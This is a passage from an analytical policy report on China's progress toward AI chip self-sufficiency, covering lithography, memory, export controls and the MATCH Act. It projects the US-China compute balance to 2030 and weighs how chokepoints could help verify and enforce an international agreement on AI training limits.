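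China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project involving Huawei had built a prototype, partly from old ASML parts. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. StratNews Global identifies precision optics as a major obstacle. American Affairs doubts parts of the Reuters account and cites it as an example of unreliable reporting on Huawei's secretive projects. Even if the Reuters account is right, commercial production would come well after the first working chips.

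A separate Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in autumn 2026 and claimed it produced more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with about 10 watts in ASML's 2007 demonstration equipment and at least 125 watts in early versions of its first production series. ASML measured its figures after the light had been collected and focused, whereas Langdao seems to have measured at the source, so Langdao's figure would probably be lower if measured the same way. The company expects to bring the light source to market in three to five years, and it is only one part of an EUV machine.

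### What self-sufficiency can mean

Forecasts of self-sufficiency may refer to who designs the chips, where the memory comes from, who builds the factory's machines, or who keeps those machines running. The best estimates for these are up to a decade apart:

| What China can do | Best estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mostly Chinese-designed AI chips | 2026 | TrendForce market projection |
| Make AI chips without foreign memory | 2027 or 2028 for most of its output, in limited numbers | Foreign stockpile runs out in 2026; CXMT may mass-produce HBM3E in 2027 |
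| Make 7 nm chips without imported lithography machines | About 2035 (2032–2038) | AI Futures Project |
| Maintain its imported machines without foreign parts | No published forecast; perhaps by the mid-2030s | Inferred from the DUV forecast |

Chinese-designed chips already dominate the market if TrendForce's projection for 2026 is right, but foreign factories may make some of them. Shanghai plans to reach 70% self-sufficiency in data-center chips by 2027. According to Jon Peddie Research, this target counts chips that Chinese companies design, manufacture or both, so a chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer would qualify.

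About half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use ordinary Chinese memory already. The date in the table is when China would be making most of its AI chips without foreign memory, which could happen simply because it had run out of foreign memory. That date would come sooner if China made fewer chips with foreign memory, and later if smuggling grew.

CXMT's memory production will depend on imported lithography machines, the hardest chipmaking tools to replace, for years after that. American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new factory in China could run with half its tools made domestically. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for about 70% self-sufficiency that year. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed a more modest target of having a fully domestic 7-nanometer line in trial operation during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. AI Futures Project thinks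 large-scale production would then follow in the early 2030s.

Maintenance is the least studied of the four. Without ASML's help, yields in Chinese factories would start to decline within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A company that can build a 7-nanometer machine can presumably also make spare parts for one, which is why the table suggests the mid-2030s. Chinese engineers might manage without ASML sooner by stripping some machines for parts to repair others. The memory maker YMTC has kept working since 2022 without American equipment or servicing, which shows that a factory can survive losing some suppliers. However, it has not had to do without ASML.

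China would be fully self-sufficient only once it met the conditions on memory, machines and maintenance for as many chips as it wanted. This suggests the mid-2030s at the earliest for 7-nanometer chips. Self-sufficiency in much more advanced chips would require EUV and would probably come in the late 2030s or later.

### Reading the market forecasts

Morgan Stanley has published two widely quoted forecasts of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips in 2030. One edition put it at 76%, up from 33% in 2024, as Index.vn reported. In April 2026, Chan, Yu and colleagues raised the figure to 86% in *China's AI Accelerators*. They expect the Chinese market to be worth $67 billion in 2030, so Chinese suppliers would sell about $58 billion worth of chips.

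These percentages measure the market share Chinese designers will win. Iluvatar is one of the domestic companies that Chan and colleagues recommend to investors, and they count its access to TSMC as an advantage. Index.vn also reports that China would still rely on foreign suppliers for DUV machines and for the lithography equipment used in HBM. So Morgan Stanley's 86% in 2030 and AI Futures Project's 2035 could both be right.

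Bernstein has forecast that Chinese supply of AI chips will exceed demand by 2028, but Epoch AI's assumptions about memory imply that China could make about 1.5 million H100e with domestic HBM that year, plus chips that use slower memory. The Institute for Progress expected the computing power available to China, including rented chips, to grow by 4.2 million H100e in 2027 alone. Bernstein's surplus would therefore require much more memory than Epoch expects, a large supply of chips like the 950PR, or a narrower definition of demand, perhaps one that excludes Chinese buyers who want Nvidia chips but cannot get them.

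China's self-sufficiency rate is also a poor measure of how it compares with the United States, because the rate doesn't count American purchases. Suppose China buys 40 units of computing power from domestic companies and 60 from abroad. If Beijing then bans imports and domestic output stays the same, the rate rises from 40% to 100%, but China adds 60% less computing power. The rate also measures spending, so when Huawei charges 60% more for a chip, its revenue share can grow even if it supplies no more chips.

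Nvidia's Chinese sales in the quarter ending in October 2026 were $2.4 billion, or about 2% of its revenue, which implies total revenue of roughly $120 billion for the quarter. That is nearly twice what Morgan Stanley expects China to spend on AI chips in all of 2030.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of export controls argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic toolmakers they would otherwise ignore. SMEE's history fits this argument. The Chinese government backed the company from 2002, but chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, and SMEE never sold its 90-nanometer model commercially. American Affairs contends that the October 2022 controls pushed leading factories to work with Chinese suppliers. Bernstein's figures show local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rising from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter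 in 2026.

That increase is evidence of substitution, but a domestic market share also rises automatically when foreign sales are blocked. Much of the progress has also been in etching, deposition and cleaning tools. In lithography, Chinese firms responded to the threat of tighter controls mainly by buying more from ASML, and their share of its equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024.

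Supporters of controls can point to EUV machines, which the Netherlands has withheld from China since 2019. Seven years later, China has at most a prototype that makes light, and SMIC is still making 7-nanometer chips while TSMC has moved on to 2-nanometer ones. The ban probably encouraged China to develop its own EUV machine, but it has so far set Chinese chipmakers back several generations. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, also argues that selling machines to China will not protect ASML's position. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), he told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use them to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out.

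Nobody can observe how fast Chinese toolmakers would have progressed without export controls, so the evidence cannot show whether the controls have delayed or hastened Chinese self-sufficiency, or by how many years. It does suggest that the effect varies by tool. Controls have probably sped up substitution where Chinese companies already had a usable product. Where they had none, as in EUV, losing access to foreign machines has so far set them back more than the extra effort to build replacements has helped. Controls with large gaps may be the worst option for Washington, because they give Chinese companies a reason to prepare and time to stockpile.

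### The MATCH Act

Gaps remain in the export controls because American, Dutch and Japanese rules differ. Chinese factories can still buy an ASML immersion machine capable of 7-nanometer work. ASML and Tokyo Electron can also service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but American toolmakers are not allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), supporters of tighter rules say Chinese companies also order equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones.

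Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress in April 2026 to close these gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and put strict controls on equipment for SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and their affiliates. It would also stop future presidents from lifting existing equipment controls on their own.

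The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that Washington could extend this by up to 90 days. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign machines through the foreign direct product rule.

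The Dutch government is lobbying against the bill, and the European Commission wants Congress to drop it. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and its chief financial officer argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of raw materials.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They also softened it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing.

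This change matters because the bill could hurt Chinese chipmakers soonest by restricting servicing. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a sales ban might not slow their growth until about the end of 2029. If American officials refused to permit servicing, Chinese yields could start to fall by late 2028. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects that, if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take them apart to learn how they work.

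## The projected balance to 2030

If Epoch AI is roughly right about Nvidia's growth, the United States will have about seven times as much AI computing power as China at the end of 2030, even if Chinese memory production grows very fast. If memory production grows more slowly, the ratio could be about 17. The ratio at the end of 2026 is about 9.

### How a stock grows

A country's compute stock changes from one year to the next as follows:

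next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips

Most of the American additions are imports, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.

Rented chips do not appear in the equation because they stay in the country where the data center is. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically moved into China, so an analyst can add it to an estimate of rented chips without double-counting.

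Analysts risk double counting when they compare the chips each country can use. If Alibaba rented 100,000 chips in Oregon, an analyst who added them to the Chinese total would have to subtract them from the American one. If the chips were in Malaysia, the analyst would have nothing to subtract from an American total that covered only chips on American soil, but would have to subtract them from a total based on ownership if an American cloud company owned them. The cases below count chips by location and list rented chips separately.

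### Published projections

Few public forecasts cover both countries. One is forthcoming from the AI Futures Project, which also made the lithography forecast. Its assumptions appear in an early version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI. The project assumes that the United States has 87% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China has 11%, and that by the end of the decade the American share falls to 84% and the Chinese share rises to almost 16%. The ratio of American to Chinese compute stock would then fall from about 8 to a little over 5. The project derives its world total, 300 gigawatts in 2030, from public information about supply bottlenecks.

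In its revised forecast, Europe 2031 projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with the yearly growth factor falling from 2.2 to 1.25. It checks this against the supply of EUV machines. About 700 should exist by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth from 2026 onward. Europe 2031 also puts China's share at about 15% in 2031, but it puts the US share slightly below 70% because it projects more building in Europe, the Gulf states, India and elsewhere than the AI Futures Project does. Those shares would give a US-to-China ratio of about 4.6.

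All these shares measure electrical power, which overstates China's share of computing power. Europe 2031 notes that China's present share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, although the underlying count leaves out smuggled chips. If the same adjustment still applied at the end of the decade, the AI Futures Project's ratio of 5 would become about 13.

An earlier forecast from the same group can now be checked. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the world's AI compute for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It projected that compute would multiply by about 2.25 each year, with chips doing 1.35 times as much arithmetic per square millimeter and factories making 1.65 times as much chip area, limited by packaging and HBM. Dean expected China's share to stay at around 12%.

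| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million (extrapolated) |
| Chinese stock, end of 2025 | About 2.2 million H100e | 1.6 to 2 million |
| Power for AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

Dean was close on the number of chips in 2025 and probably too low for 2026. He was also close on China. His largest error was expecting half the electricity that Europe 2031 now estimates. He also thought China would pool its computing power in a single national project, but in late 2026 its chips were still spread across dozens of sites and many companies.

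In a 2025 follow-up, the AI Futures Project argued that enforcement of chip controls could decide whether the American lead in AI shrank to near zero by 2030 or stayed strong beyond 2035. Enforcement has been uneven since then, but the group has more recently assumed that the United States will still have more than five times as much compute as China at the end of the decade.

The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China will have 10,524 exaFLOPS of AI computing power in 2030, according to Global Times. The figure is probably for 16-bit precision, because *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives that precision for the official figure it lists alongside IDC's earlier forecasts. At 16-bit, the forecast converts to about 10.6 million H100e, or half that if the figure is 8-bit.

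IDC's forecasts for China have been too low before. Tao reports that in 2025 IDC expected China to reach 2,782 exaFLOPS in 2028. It now expects 2,576.5 in 2026, which puts China almost two years ahead of the old forecast. The new forecast implies growth of 42% a year after 2026, compared with the 146% that officials reported for the year to September. A slowdown is plausible because Huawei's supply of foreign memory is running out, but IDC's record suggests that the figure of 10.6 million may be too low.

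Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of the China Center for Information Industry Development, gives nearly the same number. He expects China to have close to 10,000 exaFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030, with 85% of it used to run trained models, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

Another Chinese forecast, which covers computing capacity in general, looks far more favorable to China. According to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and that China's share will reach 30% by 2030. The current shares imply a US–China ratio of about 2, much lower than any estimate for AI chips.

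Outsiders know little about what China plans to build. Federal Reserve staff charted planned AI clusters through 2030 but left China out because they had too little information.

### Three cases

The totals in the three cases below are this report's own calculations from published figures. They are not forecasts, and no source has endorsed them. All three cases use the same American figures, which lean in China's favor.

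The United States starts with 37 million H100e at the end of 2026. Each year it adds 72% of Nvidia's output, matching the share of world compute that has ended up in the country since 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. A constant growth rate between those years gives about 48 million in 2027. After 2028, yearly American additions stay at their 2028 level.

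This estimate leaves out every chip from Google, Amazon and AMD. It also assumes that growth stops in 2028, although Epoch AI finds that the world's quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the United States would add about 144 million H100e in 2028, twice the figure used here.

The projection starts China at 4 million H100e. The official total was 2.6 million in September and should be about 3 million by the end of December. A 10% share of the world total would be about 5 million. ServerNews reported an Institute for Progress forecast of 3.6 million for 2026, excluding rented chips.

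In the **Chinese memory only** scenario, China gets no foreign chips or memory after 2026. Production of chips with Chinese HBM reaches 1.5 million H100e in 2028 and then doubles each year. The 2028 figure is in line with Epoch's model after adding Huawei's competitors. Chips with slower Chinese memory, like Huawei's 950PR, add 0.4 million H100e a year, about as much as in 2026.

**The optimistic memory ramp** follows the same path to 2028, then rises to 18 million H100e for Huawei in 2030, the top of Epoch's generous range. Other Chinese companies make half as much as Huawei, for a total of 27 million.

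In the **continued access** scenario, Chinese production is the same as in the case with only Chinese memory, but Washington licenses exports, Beijing lets the chips in, smuggling continues and the November 2026 rule on remote access has little effect. Imports and smuggling grow in 2027 as the Institute for Progress forecast, then double every year. Rented chips also double every year.

| Million H100e | Chinese memory only | Optimistic memory ramp | Continued access |
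|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese stock, end of 2026 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chips with Chinese HBM, 2027–2030 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1.5, 6.4, 27 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 6 |
| Chips with slower Chinese memory | 0.4 a year | 0.4 a year | 0.4 a year |
| Legal imports, 2027–2030 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Smuggled chips, 2027–2030 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| Retired chips, both countries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chinese stock, end of 2030** | **17** | **41** | **39** |
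| US stock, end of 2026 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| US additions, 2027–2030 | 35, 72, 72, 72 | 35, 72, 72, 72 | 35, 72, 72, 72 |
| **US stock, end of 2030** | **288** | **288** | **288** |
| Stock ratio, end of 2026 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stock ratio, end of 2028 | 21 | 21 | 13 |
| **Stock ratio, end of 2030** | **17** | **7** | **7** |
| Chips rented abroad, 2030 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Ratio if China's rented chips count | 17 | 7 | 5 |

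China's stock of computing power grows fourfold in the slowest case and about tenfold in the other two, while the American stock grows almost eightfold. In all three cases China falls further behind until 2028, because Nvidia's output rises sharply before Chinese memory production does. With the optimistic ramp, the ratio of American to Chinese stock then drops from 21 to 7 in two years, and two-thirds of the Chinese stock at the end of 2030 is added that year.

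In the slowest case, China's computing power grows about fourfold between 2026 and 2030, as it does in the IDC–Inspur forecast. The totals differ because IDC starts from a lower figure.

The optimistic ramp and continued access could also happen together. China would then have about 64 million H100e on its own soil in 2030, for a ratio of 4.5. Including rented chips, it would have about 86 million, for a ratio of 3.4.

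### Whether the ratio and dependence fall together

Dependence and the stock ratio have already begun to move separately. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall, as local chipmakers* (2026). The stock ratio hardly changed over roughly the same period.

China's accelerator market may have shrunk as domestic companies took it over. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) puts 2025 accelerator sales in China at about 4 million, including 2.36 million from Nvidia and AMD. TrendForce expected Chinese companies' shipments of high-end chips to grow by 83% in 2026. If all their accelerator sales grew at that rate, they would sell about 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, the market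 would total about 3.3 million, a sixth smaller than in 2025. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of figures may not cover the same chips.

In the scenario where China has only domestic memory, by 2030 it makes all its new AI chips without foreign processors or memory, but it is almost twice as far behind the US as in 2026. The US can no longer hurt China by withholding chips or HBM, yet China is further from the equality that the parity argument calls for.

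If China keeps its access to foreign chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 9 to 7. But foreign chips provide 64% of the computing power China adds between 2027 and 2030, and China rents another 22 million H100-equivalents. The American government could cut off access to the rented chips within months and stop new deliveries.

The ratio and the dependence fall together only with the optimistic ramp, and only from 2029. That case ends with almost the same ratio as continued access, so a negotiator cannot judge from the ratio alone how much pressure Washington could still apply.

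In all three cases China still needs imported lithography machines in 2030. The optimistic ramp, which brings China closest to the US with its own chips, is also the most exposed to controls on these machines. It needs the most of them, and a sales ban like the one in the MATCH Act would start to limit it around the end of 2029, just before the year with most of the growth.

### What moves the answer most

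Each row of the next table changes only one assumption and shows the resulting stock ratio at the end of 2030, excluding rented chips.

| Change | Chinese memory only | Optimistic memory ramp | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| No new chips from Taiwan after 2027 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| US additions stay at their 2026 level | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese HBM output slips by a year | 27 | 20 | 9 |
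| Power shortages halve US additions from 2028 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| No legal imports into China | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Chips retire after four years | 20 | 7 | 7 |

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would shrink the ratio fastest, by stopping American growth. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. The table assumes that both countries lose all foreign chip supplies while Chinese factories run normally. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly argues that a war would disrupt Chinese production less, since that production is hard to cut off without bombing the factories. The assumption still overstates Chinese production, because a wartime blockade could stop deliveries of chemicals, spare parts and lithography machines. It also understates American supply, because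 TSMC already runs a factory in Arizona.

China could suffer more economic damage than the United States from a Taiwan crisis and still gain ground in AI computing power. Epoch AI concludes that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, but that figure covers chips of all kinds across each country's whole economy. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* adds that the United States would become more vulnerable if China stopped depending on Taiwanese factories before the United States did.

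**American investment.** If American companies kept adding 23 million H100e a year instead of tripling that rate by 2028, the United States would have 129 million at the end of 2030, less than half of what it would have with the tripling. The companies may have trouble paying for the faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then require outside money or savings. A slump would probably reduce Chinese spending too, an effect not included in the table.

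Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, an article on an investment site, cites Goldman Sachs estimates of spending in 2026, $764 billion for the big American companies and $102 billion for the Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that computing power cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without sanctions. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.6 gives 12, which is close to the ratio of the two countries' additions in 2026 assumed here, about 23 million H100e to 2 million.

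**HBM yields.** The optimistic ramp depends so heavily on 2030 that a one-year delay would raise the ratio from 7 to 20. CXMT's poor yields in late 2026 make such a delay plausible. Faster progress would help China just as much. If Chinese factories got three times as much usable memory from their wafers as the slowest case assumes, the ratio in that case would also end at about 7. But Epoch already assumes some improvement, and a tripling on top of that is unlikely.

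**Electricity.** The American additions assumed for 2028 would need 79 gigawatts of new power each year if they used as much power per H100e as OpenAI's fleet did in 2025. *US vs China*, an unsigned website whose figures deserve caution, says the United States added about 60 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2025 and China about 540. New chips will need much less power per H100e. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, though companies tend to choose flattering measures. If new chips used a third as much power per H100e as OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the additions would need 26 gigawatts a year, which would still be a strain. The same website says American buyers wait 143 weeks for a transformer, compared with 48 in China.

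China's surplus electricity does not help it much while chips are scarce. Even at Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, China's whole stock in the optimistic case would need about 86 gigawatts in 2030. *US vs China* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China will have about 400 gigawatts to spare by then. A power shortage could reduce the US–China ratio by slowing the United States, but China's spare power cannot make up for its shortage of memory.

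**Licensing.** Without legal imports, the ratio in the continued-access scenario would end at 12 instead of 7. The import figures also assume looser US export policy than the January 2026 rule, which covers chips like the H200. Supplying 8 million H100e with H200s would take 8 million chips, more than Nvidia's total 2026 output of 5.9 million, so American officials would have to approve newer models. Exports can also reduce the American stock. The Institute for Progress argues that while chip supply is tight, the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported, because the same factory capacity could have made a newer chip. The table leaves out this effect, which would lower the ratio a little further.

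**Chip lifetime.** Retiring old chips makes little difference to the projected balance. The Institute for Progress finds that earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for about four years. If both countries retired every chip at that age, all the chips in service at the end of 2026 would be gone by the end of 2030. But both countries' stocks grow so fast that these chips would otherwise make up only a small part of each stock in 2030, except in the slowest-growth case for China, where they would be a quarter.

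### What parity by 2030 would take

To reach parity at the end of 2030, China would need about 288 million H100e. On Epoch's projection for Chinese memory, it would have about 7 million at the end of 2028, so it would have to add about 281 million over the next two years, or 140 million a year. That is 40% more than Epoch expects Nvidia to make for the whole world in 2028. The optimistic ramp reaches less than a fifth of that rate, and only in the second year. For 2027, McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

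The two countries could also reach parity if the United States stopped adding computing power. In the optimistic case, China has 41 million H100e at the end of 2030, a total the United States should pass within the first two months of 2027. For the two to be equal in 2030, American companies would have to stop almost immediately and add no chips for four years.

A combination of less extreme events could bring the two countries near parity. If the memory ramp succeeded, foreign chips and rentals continued, and American additions stayed at their 2026 level, the United States would have 129 million H100e and Chinese companies could use 86 million, a ratio of 1.5. Much of the computing power available to Chinese companies would be foreign, so China would not be self-sufficient. To come near parity with domestic chips alone, China would need something like the optimistic ramp together with the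 loss of Taiwan's factories.

China has a better chance of catching up in the 2030s. In the last year of the optimistic case, it adds 27 million H100e while America adds 72 million. But total stocks respond slowly to changes in annual additions. If both countries added 72 million a year from 2031 onward, America's stock would still be 1.6 times China's at the end of 2035.

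## The case for agreeing before China is self-sufficient

China will probably still be far behind the United States in 2030. By then, however, it may make most of its AI chips without foreign memory, and by the mid-2030s it may not need foreign lithography machines either. The closing-window argument treats the end of this dependence as a deadline. It has five steps:

1. China cannot yet make all the AI chips it wants without foreign chips, parts and machines.
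2. This dependence makes a compute agreement easier to verify, gives Washington something to bargain with and provides a way to punish violations.
3. The dependence will end, probably in the 2030s.
4. After that, nothing else will do these jobs as well.
5. The two countries should therefore reach an agreement first.

The forecasts for Chinese memory and machines support the claims that China is dependent now and will become less so. But this dependence may help an agreement less than the argument assumes, and something else might serve the same purpose.

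### Who makes the argument

Several published works make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. The closest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), an unusually detailed draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues warn that "the loosening of supply chain bottlenecks" becomes more likely the longer governments wait. But they do not treat Chinese self-sufficiency as the deadline, and they put more weight on other reasons to hurry, such as the difficulty of predicting when AI will become dangerous.

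Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking the chip supply chain early because many ways of checking compliance with an agreement depend on it. They think monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines could prevent secret chip production for years, unless other ways of making chips become viable. This fits the argument that the window for an agreement is closing, but they set no date and do not single out China.

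In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. If they are right, governments have more time to reach an agreement than the closing-window argument implies.

Other calls for urgency aim instead to keep China behind. The AI developer Anthropic argued that "the strategic window for export controls is now," because the first nation to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, calls lithography tools an optimal chokepoint for limiting China's computing power. A supporter of a compute agreement could accept their view of the chokepoints but disagree about what to use them for.

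### How the MIRI draft would work

The MIRI draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

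Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the limit. Inspectors would also track new chips from die and memory production through packaging to installation at a declared site. Any factory whose production they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

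Chokepoints can help such an agreement in three ways. Inspectors can verify compliance by counting new chips at the few factories that make them. Governments can use chips and machines as leverage, offering them to countries that join and withholding them from those that refuse. They can also enforce the agreement by cutting off a country that breaks the rules.

### Verification

Fewer than 20 facilities make the world's leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so counting new chips is much easier than finding old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them, and found that six include tracking chip production. They divide checking compliance into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under monitoring and finding hidden ones. They are fairly confident that new chips can be kept under monitoring, because a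 factory able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. As a last resort, governments could stop production at the few sites involved.

However, the concentrated supply chain these works describe is mostly the one behind American chips. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence on TSMC's logic dies and packaging, the three big HBM makers, and ASML's EUV machines. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the company's expected output for 2026, probably uses none of these. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's own emerging supply chain but still consider it feasible to monitor existing production. They suggest recognizing AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, but this would not work for the 950PR.

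Inspectors would therefore have to visit Chinese factories to count Chinese-made chips, and even today they would need Beijing's permission. The chokepoints still provide some evidence from outside China. ASML knows how many machines it has sold to China and still services many of them, so Western governments can estimate the most chips Chinese factories could produce and compare this with what China declares.

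### Leverage

Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on chipmaking equipment. One is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which would make approval the default for chip sales between members but require both the United States and China to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment. They treat equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join the agreement, build factories, and keep them after withdrawing.

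Washington could thus keep blocking lithography sales to China after China joined. The draft would also restrict research on better ways to make AI chips. If that covered China's work on HBM and lithography, Beijing would be agreeing to slow the projects meant to end its dependence. This would help preserve the chokepoints but make the agreement much less attractive to China.

The draft uses its leverage mainly to get other countries to join. It assumes that China's leaders have come to fear superintelligence and have therefore already decided to help lead the coalition. A supporter of the closing-window argument who wants to use chokepoints to get China to negotiate is relying on them for more than the draft does.

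Recent events suggest that Washington would gain much more leverage by offering access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines than by offering finished chips. Beijing has kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out, but it has asked for looser controls on HBM, and Chinese factories have stockpiled ASML machines. It is unclear whether this leverage could produce a lasting deal.

### Enforcement

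The MIRI draft would set up an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, to rule on violations and approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Because the council would decide by consensus, either country could block a ruling against itself or an inspection on its own territory.

The draft still allows a country to act alone, as a last resort, through "protective actions" ranging from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes on data centers. Governments are expected to try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions. Chokepoints give Washington a serious response short of an attack. AEI proposes restricting the servicing of DUV machines already in China, and an agreement could reserve this step as a penalty.

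Cutting off China's foreign suppliers would be a slow penalty, because Chinese chip yields would take a year or more to start falling. If China openly abandoned the agreement, the 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger data center could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. If the limit were a thousand times higher, they would need about five months. A cutoff therefore could not stop a determined violator in time, but it could still deter one, because a country that lost its suppliers would have to finish the AI race with roughly the chips it already had.

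### The same agreement in 2027 and 2032

Suppose the two countries sign an agreement like the MIRI draft in 2027, when China is getting some chips from abroad and making others at SMIC with imported machines. Inspectors can count the foreign chips in Taiwan before they are shipped. If China keeps its access to foreign chips, as in the continued-access case described earlier, about 60% of the computing power it adds in 2027 comes from foreign factories. If it loses that access, inspectors have to count all of China's new chips in China.

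Suppose the United States and China sign the same agreement in 2032, when Chinese factories are already making 7-nanometer chips on Chinese machines. 2032 is the earliest date for this in the AI Futures Project forecast, and it may well be too early.

| Check | Signed in 2027 | Signed in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips made in Taiwan | Works with Taiwan's cooperation | Works with Taiwan's cooperation |
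| Count chips made in China | Needs Beijing's consent | Needs Beijing's consent |
| Look for a secret Chinese factory | ASML's sales and service records, satellites, informants | Satellites and informants |
| Find existing large data centers | Satellites | Satellites |
| Find other existing chips | Sales records for many foreign chips | Chinese records for most of the newer chips |
| Monitor chips at declared sites | Needs consent | Needs consent |
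| Punish a violation by withholding machines and servicing | Reduces output after a year or more | Little effect |

Most of the checks work equally well in 2027 and 2032, but between those years the United States loses an outside source of evidence about Chinese factories and a way to punish violations.

Evidence from outside China could matter a lot, because a small production line can make many chips. Huawei needs only about 4,500 wafers a month to make all the 950-series chips that Epoch expects in 2026, equivalent to more than half a million H100e. In 2027, a secret line of that size would need imported machines, and ASML might notice that some were missing from the factories where it expected to service them. In 2032, only Chinese companies would have records of the machines. But ASML's records are imperfect even now, because Chinese firms reportedly move machines between factories.

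ASML's records also help only the United States. China would want to check American compliance too, but no Chinese company is a comparable supplier to American data centers, so China would have to rely on inspections and its own intelligence in either year.

### Chips already in China

Counting new chips doesn't account for the ones China already has. With 1,000 hidden H100e, China could break the MIRI draft's training limit in 12 days. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in more than 500 times that amount by the end of 2025.

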